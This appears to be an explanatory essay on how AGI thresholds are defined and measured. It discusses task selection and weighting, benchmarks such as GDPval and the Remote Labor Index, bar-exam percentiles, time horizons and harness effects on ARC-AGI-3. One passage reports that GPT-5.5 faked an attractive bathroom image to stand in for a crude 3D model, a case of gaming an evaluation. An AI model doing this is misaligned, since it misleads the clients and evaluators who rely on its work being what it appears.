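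Their proposed goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, which avoids an endless list of tests for skills it already has. A percentile on familiar tasks doesn't measure this speed. For example, a system at the 40th percentile in bookkeeping that reaches the 95th after a day's practice may be worth more to an employer than one that stays at the 60th.

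As a threshold, though, SAI has most of the problems of AGI. Its requirement, "any task" people can do, is broader than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work," and a tester still has to choose which tasks to teach the system. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "useful" or set a time limit, so a system that needed ten years to learn plumbing might count as well as one that needed an hour. Their criticism is more persuasive as advice about research goals. They fear that researchers who take people as the model of generality will try to imitate human abilities and neglect valuable work that no person can do.

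### Replacing one threshold with several

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate names to several stages of AI development. Todd recommends this approach and lists the group's definitions.

| Threshold | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all of an AGI project's coding, replacing its entire software engineering staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can fully automate AI research and development |
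| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the project's top human researcher is "2x greater" than that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best people is "2x greater" than their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

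The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are easier to test than AGI because each concerns a single activity, so nobody has to decide how to weigh a good translation against a bad set of accounts. A company could also check fairly directly whether its software still needed engineers. But the definition of an Automated Coder needs careful reading, because Narayanan's account of programming suggests that AI can write nearly all the code while people still decide what to build and whether it works. If those decisions are part of an engineer's work, a system that writes all the code has not yet replaced the engineers.

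TED-AI is a broad threshold, stricter than most definitions of AGI. It doesn't specify how much "virtually all" excludes or who counts as a top expert. The two superintelligence definitions also require a scale on which the distances between people are meaningful. Suppose the median researcher scored 50 on a scale of research skill and the best scored 80. If "2x greater" means twice as large, a Superintelligent AI Researcher would have to score 140, because its lead over the best researcher must be twice the 30-point gap between the best and the median. Percentiles can't express this, because they stop at 100 however far a system is ahead of everyone.

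AI companies already use narrow thresholds in their safety rules. DeepMind tests its models for specific dangerous abilities, as the section on its levels described. According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, OpenAI grades models on their capacity for AI self-improvement and gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating in November 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Iron Makes Iron* reports that the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

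People who had studied the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She said Anthropic appeared to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

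Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that share depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but some sceptics point to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing. Redactions prevent outsiders from checking either view.

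A narrow threshold can therefore be as vague as AGI, and the company that has to act on it may also be the one that judges whether it has been crossed. But a narrow threshold avoids more of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections than AGI does. Hacking or automated AI research could have effects before the technology spreads through the economy, because an attacker or an AI company can use the ability at once. It is also clearer what to do when a model crosses a narrow threshold. If a model becomes good at hacking, its developer can isolate it more strictly and warn the people who defend likely targets, whereas learning that the model is generally intelligent would not suggest any particular precaution.

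A list of narrow thresholds covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to include. A government would also learn little from it about Todd's main concern, an AI that can take over whole jobs, because such a system could be unexceptional at everything on the list. Someone would have to test the system on a wide range of ordinary work to detect that ability.

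## Which tasks to count

Testing whether AI can take over ordinary work requires a list of tasks, and no list is neutral. The examiner's system scored 50 in translation, 20 in bookkeeping, 90 in summarising and 96 in spreadsheet repair. Its mean was 64 because she counted the four tasks equally. If she worked for small shops that mostly needed a bookkeeper, she might give bookkeeping 70 per cent of the weight and the other tasks 10 per cent each, and the same scores would average 38. For an office that mostly wanted summaries, she might give summarising the 70 per cent, and they would average 80.

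### Kinds of work and their weights

A list of all cognitive tasks comes closest to what people mean by general intelligence. It would include unpaid activities such as planning a family holiday, learning a card game or working out why a friend is upset. Nobody can write down every task or say how much each should count, so a test can only use a sample, which reflects what the tester thinks is important.

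Paid work has clearer limits, and its tasks can be weighted using existing wage statistics. But it leaves out everything people do for themselves and one another without pay, and it includes physical jobs such as plumbing unless the tester excludes them. Remote work is even easier to test, because people and AI can start from the same files, but it leaves out much of the thinking that people do in hospitals, classrooms and shops.

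Which occupations count as digital also depends on a cut-off. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, counts an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks are digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. In some of these occupations, up to 40 per cent of the work may therefore happen away from a computer, and a perfect score would not show whether AI can do it.

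The tester then has to decide how much each task counts. Equal weights treat a short email and a month-long audit alike. Weighting by hours favours slow work, and weighting by wages favours well-paid work. The choice makes a large difference because a few tasks are worth far more than the rest. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, each valued by the time it takes and the median wage for the job. The average value is $391, and half the tasks are worth less than about $147, but the most valuable is worth about $32,000. That task gets less than 0.1 per cent of the total weight if all tasks count equally, and about 6 per cent if they are weighted by value.

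OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but took 30 tasks from each, so every occupation has the same weight in the full list, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn.

Weights can also change which system comes out ahead. The Remote Labor Index, a test that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from freelance projects, has results by number of projects and by money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported these figures at launch:

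| System | Projects completed | Money earned, out of $143,991 | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less. They differed by only about one project, which is weak evidence that either model was better. For all four systems, the share of money earned was lower than the share of projects completed, which means they mostly succeeded at the cheaper projects.

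A tester must also choose between short tasks with a marking key and projects that last for days or weeks. Short tasks take little time, so a test can include hundreds of them, and markers will rarely disagree. Long projects are closer to a real job because the worker has to plan, remember earlier decisions and notice mistakes, but these projects often have no single right answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that work could satisfy a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked people to judge each piece of work as a whole.

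Software cannot yet replace human evaluators well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which AI systems still do poorly. If testers kept only the tasks that software could mark reliably, they would probably leave out much of the work that AI does worst.

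### Two tests of digital work

OpenAI's test and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Both compare AI with professionals on digital work, but the best AI results at launch were about 48 per cent on OpenAI's test and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote tasks based on their work | Mostly past projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
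| Range | 44 occupations in nine sectors | 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork |
| Size | 1,320 tasks; experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Question for the graders | Which work is better, the AI's or the professional's? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's work, and is it at least as good as the professional's? |
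| Best result at launch | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, it chose the mainly digital occupations that paid the most in total wages. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. A second expert in the same occupation ranked the human and AI versions without being told which was which, though Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Each comparison usually took more than an hour. Two experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time.

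Mazeika and colleagues instead advertised on Upwork for freelancers who would sell them past work, and paid an average of $41 a project. They excluded projects that needed physical labour, a team or contact with a client. They also excluded work that their web viewer could not display, such as back-end programming, or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Three evaluators judged each AI submission by majority vote. They agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly every submission failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

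The same model, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval but a completion rate of 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to the length of its projects and to AI being weaker at multimedia work than at text. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, such as preparing a price quote or a report on an insurance claim. The Remote Labor Index requires work that evaluators can see or hear, so it has many projects in animation, 3D design and music. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features.

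Project length is a less convincing explanation. On GDPval, the models' win rates fell as tasks got longer, but when the Center for AI Safety tested newer models on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly with project length. The newer models still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours.

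The harness also held the AI back at first. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems tested on the Remote Labor Index had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The developers later allowed more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4 per cent of projects, so the type of work probably explains more of the gap than the harness does.

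Both teams drew conclusions that fit the tasks they had chosen. OpenAI wrote that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". Mazeika and colleagues wrote that "most economically valuable remote work" was far beyond the systems they tested. This second claim goes further than their evidence, because their projects cover barely a third of Upwork's categories and lean towards visual work. Brand and Burnham conclude that both tests are useful but that neither fully measures what its name suggests.

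### Scores in 2026

By July 2026, the highest score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to about 16 per cent. The Center for AI Safety gives 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, gives 16.1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3.

Some of this increase may come from better testing conditions. The newer systems had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for each of the other two. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's projects as examples and judged that no client would accept any of them as finished work.

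Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 per cent of its GDPval comparisons with professionals and tied 14 per cent. More recent results are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has run newer systems on GDPval tasks, but it uses another AI model to compare their work with that of other systems, not with that of professionals. In June 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.8 an Elo rating of 1890. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, are based on competitors' results against one another, so this score does not show how often the model matches a professional.

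A perfect score on GDPval would not mean that AI could do the 44 jobs it covers. Each request contains all the information the worker needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client wants. When OpenAI cut the requests to less than half their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context.

GDPval also does not test whether AI can check its work well enough to do without a person. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes for a task, and GPT-5 needed about four and a half, so it was about 90 times as fast. But an expert took 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert then redid the 61 per cent of tasks that GPT-5 didn't win, the average time was

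4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

and the job went only 1.12 times as fast as before. Two and a half times that gain would still be far from 90, so a list without the checking would greatly exaggerate how much time AI saves.

### Full and partial marks

Even when testers agree on a list of tasks, their scores are not comparable if some give marks for unfinished work and others don't. If a system gets the first nine of ten steps right in every task but fails the last, it scores 90 per cent with partial credit and zero if only finished tasks count.

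News reports do not always specify whether a score is the share of tasks a model finished or an average that includes partial credit. Business Standard reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The article doesn't specify which kind of score these are. Without that information, readers can't treat 72.6 per cent as the share of computer tasks that Astra can do, or compare it with another model's full-completion score.

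Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 public tasks from professional work, reports both figures for the same runs and shows how much the choice can matter.

| System | Tasks passed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Opus 5.5 passed slightly more tasks than Astra but scored lower with partial credit. Astra passed fewer than half of the tasks, but a reader who saw only its partial-credit score of 73.1 per cent might think it could do nearly three-quarters of the work. Business Standard reports a different figure for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, 59.3 per cent, perhaps because OpenAI used a different version or set-up.

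The more useful score depends on the claim. Partial credit is a reasonable guide to how much an AI helps a person who will finish the job. The share of finished tasks matters more if the claim is that AI can replace the person, since a tax return with one section missing, for example, is not ready to file.

### The moving basket of work

A list of paid work also goes out of date, partly because of automation. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do much of their work. ParrotRobot (2025) points out in a forum post, *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, that it would still make no sense to say that farm machines outperform people at most economically valuable work. Farming is now a small part of the economy because people moved to other jobs.

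Suppose people in a country work 100 million hours a week, and AI learns to do 60 million of them. AI can then do 60 per cent of the work on the original list of tasks. The displaced workers find 60 million hours of new work, of which AI can do 10 million, and it still can't do the other 40 million hours of original work. If the list is updated to the tasks people now do, AI can do only 10 per cent of the work, though it has not become any worse. Weighting tasks by spending instead of hours has a similar effect, since automated goods tend to get cheaper and take up less of people's spending.

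ParrotRobot would judge AI by the tasks that exist after the economy has adjusted, so AI would have to do more than half of the valuable work at that point. A commenter called robo objects that this could hide an enormous change. Someone in 1800 who asked what share of the modern economy went on mechanised farming and what share on top hats would get two tiny numbers, and might conclude that neither mattered. Robo therefore prefers to measure AI by the value of work today. ParrotRobot replies that ordinary software might then count as AGI if it gradually took over half of today's tasks during the next fifty years.

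A list of the tasks people do today is more useful to a bookkeeper who wants to know whether her job is at risk, but a list of the tasks people do in the future is closer to a test of generality, because it shows whether people can still find work that AI cannot do. Anyone who claims or predicts that AI will do "most work" should give the date of the list they are using.

When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs that the calculators could not do. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to be different, because a system that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have enough general skill to learn the new jobs too. This is plausible but only a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving an AI system kinds of work that did not exist when its developer trained it.

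Keeping the old list makes it easier to compare results over time. The Remote Labor Index includes a measure of how much AI reduces the cost of a fixed set of projects, much as a price index follows the cost of the same groceries. But even a fixed task can get easier. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5 per cent of GDPval tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that takes the test in 2026 can look up what happened.

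### The argument that generality is relative

The examiner could move the system's mean from 38 to 80 just by changing the weights. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this kind of dependence into a formal argument that AGI is not a property of a system alone. He writes the claim that a system *A* is AGI as

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*)

where *T* is the set of possible tasks, *μ* is a distribution that gives the probability of each task, *Π* measures performance, and *B* is the system's budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tools. His definition has nine conditions, including learning and the use of tools. The one for breadth requires that, for a task drawn at random from *μ*,

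probability(performance ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the share of failures that the tester will tolerate. For example, *δ* = 0.05 allows the system to fail 5 per cent of the time.

His first theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. He proves this by taking one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and treating each as a complete list. If the pass mark falls between the two results, the system passes on one list and fails on the other. A related theorem shows that if a critic may choose any weights, the system's lowest average is its result on its worst task. In the examiner's test, that would be 20, for bookkeeping. Someone who favors the system could make the average 96 by counting only spreadsheet repair.

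Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make a system fail, but his theorem is weaker. In it, he adds a task the system fails and gives it a weight larger than *δ*. If the system passes everything on the original list and *δ* is 5 per cent, the new task must make up more than 5 per cent of the new list. A smaller change is enough only if the system is already close to the limit. For instance, if it fails 4 per cent of the original list, a new task with slightly more than 1 per cent of the weight would push it over the limit.

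The argument proves that "this system is AGI" is incomplete until somebody specifies the tasks and their weights, but it doesn't show that sensible lists must give different results, because nobody would propose a single-task list. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence that realistic lists can give very different results. A system that passed every task in *T* would meet the breadth condition whatever the weights, so the weights should matter less as AI systems fail fewer tasks.

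Majumdar goes too far when he concludes that predictions of AGI's arrival are category errors. That would be true only of predictions that didn't specify the tasks. A car's fuel consumption also depends on where and how someone drives it, but regulators can compare cars on a standard route. AI testers could similarly agree on a standard list of tasks, although they would have to justify their choices.

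### One failure and many successes

Some claims about AGI are easier to disprove than to prove. If a company says its system can do everything people typically can, critics need to find only one ordinary task that most adults can do and the system cannot. The failure should persist with good instructions and suitable software, since otherwise the set-up may have caused it. A claim about "most" tasks is harder to refute because it allows some failures, so critics would have to show that failures are common.

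No finite list of successes can prove a claim about every task. A system that fails one task in a hundred has an 11 per cent chance of passing 220 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake (0.99^220 ≈ 0.11). Majumdar uses similar reasoning to show that no number of tests can settle whether a system is AGI under every possible distribution of tasks, because the tests may not have included a task the system fails.

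A tester can conclude much more about a system if she has fixed the distribution of tasks. If the system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from a known list, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than about 1 per cent of that list. But the result covers only the kinds of task on the list. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a system with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index might still be worse than people at tutoring or managing a project, because the index includes neither.

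### When the claimant chooses the tasks

No list of tasks is complete, so a company can make a system look more general by testing it on what it does best. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition does not require generality if the person making the claim can pick or change the tasks when making it. He thinks the range of subjects should be fixed before anyone sees the results, and that any later change should be declared openly. He would apply changes only to future results and make sure people can still interpret the old ones.

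He considers who wrote the list separately from what it covers, since a developer's test can be broader and more demanding than an outsider's. For each definition, he would record who wrote it, who benefits from the result, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules.

GDPval does fairly well by these standards, though OpenAI both wrote it and sells some of the models it tests. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks so that others could use them, and a model from its competitor Anthropic scored highest at launch. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on the answers but also harder for outsiders to judge whether the projects are typical.

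A company can also choose which results to emphasise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 100 per cent on a hacking test, and 99.9 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the last achieved with a special harness. Business Standard reports less impressive figures from OpenAI, including 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-stage work processes. OpenAI did not hide these results, and they are closer to the "economically valuable work" in its definition of AGI. But a reader who saw only the highest scores might think AI had little left to learn.

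Independent testers could reduce this problem by drawing projects at random from those that clients post after a model's release. The developer could not have chosen them or trained the model on them. The testers would still have to decide which clients and which kinds of work to include.

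## Which people to compare with, and under what conditions

After choosing the tasks, a tester has to choose people to do them. Her choice of people can change a system's percentile as much as the choice of weights changed the examiner's mean. The time and tools she allows them also affect the percentile.

### From skilled adults to all adults

Suppose a share *p* of adults have a skill, and a system does at least as well as a share *q* of them. If it also beats every adult without the skill, the only people ahead of it are the skilled adults who do better, and they make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the population. Its percentile among all adults is therefore

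1 − *p*(1 − *q*)

If 5 per cent of adults can keep a company's books and the system performs as well as the median bookkeeper, it is at the 97.5th percentile of adults. The table gives results for other values.

| Share of adults with the skill | 10th percentile of skilled adults | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 75 | 95 |
| 5% | 95.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.5% | 99.55 | 99.75 | 99.95 |

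If only one adult in 200 has a skill, a poor practitioner and an excellent one are less than half a percentile point apart when ranked among all adults. Rounding to the nearest whole percentile would hide most of that difference. Nearly all adults have abilities such as memory and attention, so for these it hardly matters whether the comparison group is all adults or only those with the ability.

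The formula also works in reverse. If *P* is the system's percentile among all adults, its percentile among skilled adults is 1 − (1 − *P*)/*p*. A reader who knows *P* but not *p* can't calculate this and may badly misjudge the system. The formula applies only if the system beats everyone without the skill. Suppose a company reports that its system is at the 90th percentile of adults for bookkeeping, but only 5% of adults can keep books. Then 10% of adults do better than the system, and at least half of them have never learned bookkeeping, so the formula doesn't apply. It can also fail on multiple-choice tests, where some people without the skill score well by guessing.

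### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and that this put it in about the top 10 per cent. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that OpenAI had not documented how it arrived at the percentile. He could approximately reproduce it using a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, on which 300 points was at the 90th percentile.

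Comparing a score with February candidates' scores is a problem because many of those candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. Martínez compared the same score with three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
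| February candidates | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. The examiners don't publish percentiles, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred the spread of total scores from the pass rate in New York.

The drop from 62nd to 45th follows from the reverse formula. On his estimates, 31 per cent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, so 69 per cent pass. GPT-4 trails 38 per cent of first-time candidates, and all of them have passed. They make up 38/69 of those who passed, or 55 per cent, which leaves GPT-4 at the 45th percentile. (The paper's abstract gives 48th, but its tables and main text give 45th.)

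If this exam were the only task, the same score of 298 would count as Expert under DeepMind's levels when compared with February candidates, Competent when compared with July candidates, and just below Competent when compared with people who had qualified as lawyers.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, recommended first-time candidates as the general comparison, and those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. That seems right. The 90th percentile may be accurate for February candidates, but few readers would have guessed that most of these "test takers" had failed before.

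Even with the best comparison group, the test conditions would not be equal. People sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text, so Martínez considers its exam effectively open-book. GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer each one, and 79.5 per cent when given worked examples and a carefully designed prompt. Martínez also doubts the essay marks because the graders departed from the official procedure.

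### The composite human

A further problem with comparing several abilities is that hardly anyone is above average at all of them. If the ten abilities in DeepMind's profiles were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten.

Correlation between abilities raises the share of people who are above the median on all ten. Suppose a person's score on each ability is a talent for that ability minus a general handicap that affects all ten, with the talents and the handicap drawn independently from the same bell curve. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median on all ten abilities only if the handicap is the smallest of the eleven draws, which happens one time in eleven. About 9 per cent of people would qualify, which is still a small minority but far more than the one in 1,024 who would qualify if the abilities were independent.

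Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten of their faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it beats is made up of different people each time. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on all ten would beat one person in 1,024 on every faculty, lose to one in 1,024 on every faculty, and have mixed results against the rest. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would still have mixed results against nine people in eleven.

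The higher the percentile, the fewer real people match the composite. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 100 billion billion would be at the 99th percentile or above on all ten. Correlation makes such people less rare than that, but they would still be far rarer than "the top 1 per cent" suggests.

Tests can also compare an AI system with the combined best results of different people. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between beating any one person across many fields and beating the best person in each field. Suppose a consultancy has one adviser who knows retail and another who knows shipping. An AI system could meet the first standard by writing better business plans than either adviser, averaged over all the firm's clients. It would still fail the second if the retail adviser wrote better plans for retail clients and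 the shipping adviser did so for shipping clients.

### How much time people get

Ngo also proposes grading AGI by time, defining a *t*-AGI as a system that does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* per task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at things like recognising objects in a picture. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or making scientific discoveries. He compares AI with experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

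The time limit applies only to people, so a system may take any amount of time. Ngo expected this to make little difference, because he thought a system that could do a task at all could usually do it with a tiny fraction of the world's computing power. He extends the idea to groups by defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could outdo all 8 billion people working together for a year.

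Commenters on Ngo's post raised two good objections. The first was that a leading physicist can answer a question about string theory in a second because of decades spent on the subject, so a one-second test of an expert also measures years of preparation. The second was that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. One commenter thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person about a month, but would need new algorithms to spend a month working out the principles of a new kind of laser sensor. Ngo replied that he did not expect AI to become capable of all one-month tasks at once, only closer together than people would otherwise expect.

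METR's time horizon also uses human time, but as a measure of task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

METR's time horizon depends on whether a system passes tasks, while Ngo's definition of a one-hour AGI requires it to beat most experts on most tasks that take an hour. Suppose a system attempts a hundred tasks that each take a skilled person an hour. If it does fifty very well and fails the rest, its time horizon is about an hour, but it is not a one-hour AGI because it can't beat most experts on most of the tasks. If it instead completes ninety to a barely acceptable standard, its horizon is longer than an hour, but it may not be a one-hour AGI because most experts would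 have done better work.

METR's time horizon figures have risen quickly. In January 2026 its *Time Horizon 1.1* put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. That figure comes mostly from software tasks, so it does not show that the model can do two days of a nurse's or a negotiator's work.

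The timings also depend on who finishes. METR calculates a task's length from the times of the people who succeeded at it. *Think Fast* (2026), another study of time horizons, uses the same approach, and only 495 of its 733 human attempts succeeded. Suppose ten people try a task, two finish in an hour, two finish in two hours and six fail. METR's method gives the task a length of about 1.4 hours, the geometric mean of the four successful times. The 1.4-hour figure doesn't show that a system that completes the task has done something most of the testers could not.

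*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, includes a group of six research tasks in which people had eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools. METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for about the full eight hours. Their scores may be higher than unaided people would have achieved.

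A time limit can change how a system ranks against the same kind of people. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a test based on programming contests, gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a rating that would put it in the top 11.8 per cent of human contestants. But the model typically did better in short contests than in long ones, where people had time to work out more sophisticated solutions. The paper concludes that the rating probably overstates the model's skill.

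### Tools and memory in ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can matter. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It is a set of simple puzzle games played on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and each game has several levels that build on earlier ones.

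The score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people. If people typically finish a level in *h* moves and the system takes *a*, it earns about (*h*/*a*)² for the level. A system that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer moves than people, but this can't make up for levels it fails to finish. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper describing the test, came out in the spring of 2026.

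ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on private games with two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when that gets too long. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

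The 99.9 per cent figure circulated widely alongside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's early coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI had complained about the test's software before Astra's launch. Its engineers explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness then in use deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to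 38.3 per cent.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) went much further with the same model, adding features to Sol's harness one at a time and measuring the effect on the 25 public games.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with the game shown as rows of numbers | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.3% |
| More moves and more time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when necessary | 65.8% |
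| Two files for notes | 70.1% |
| Every past image stored, for the model to inspect again | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for any part of an image | 99.0% |

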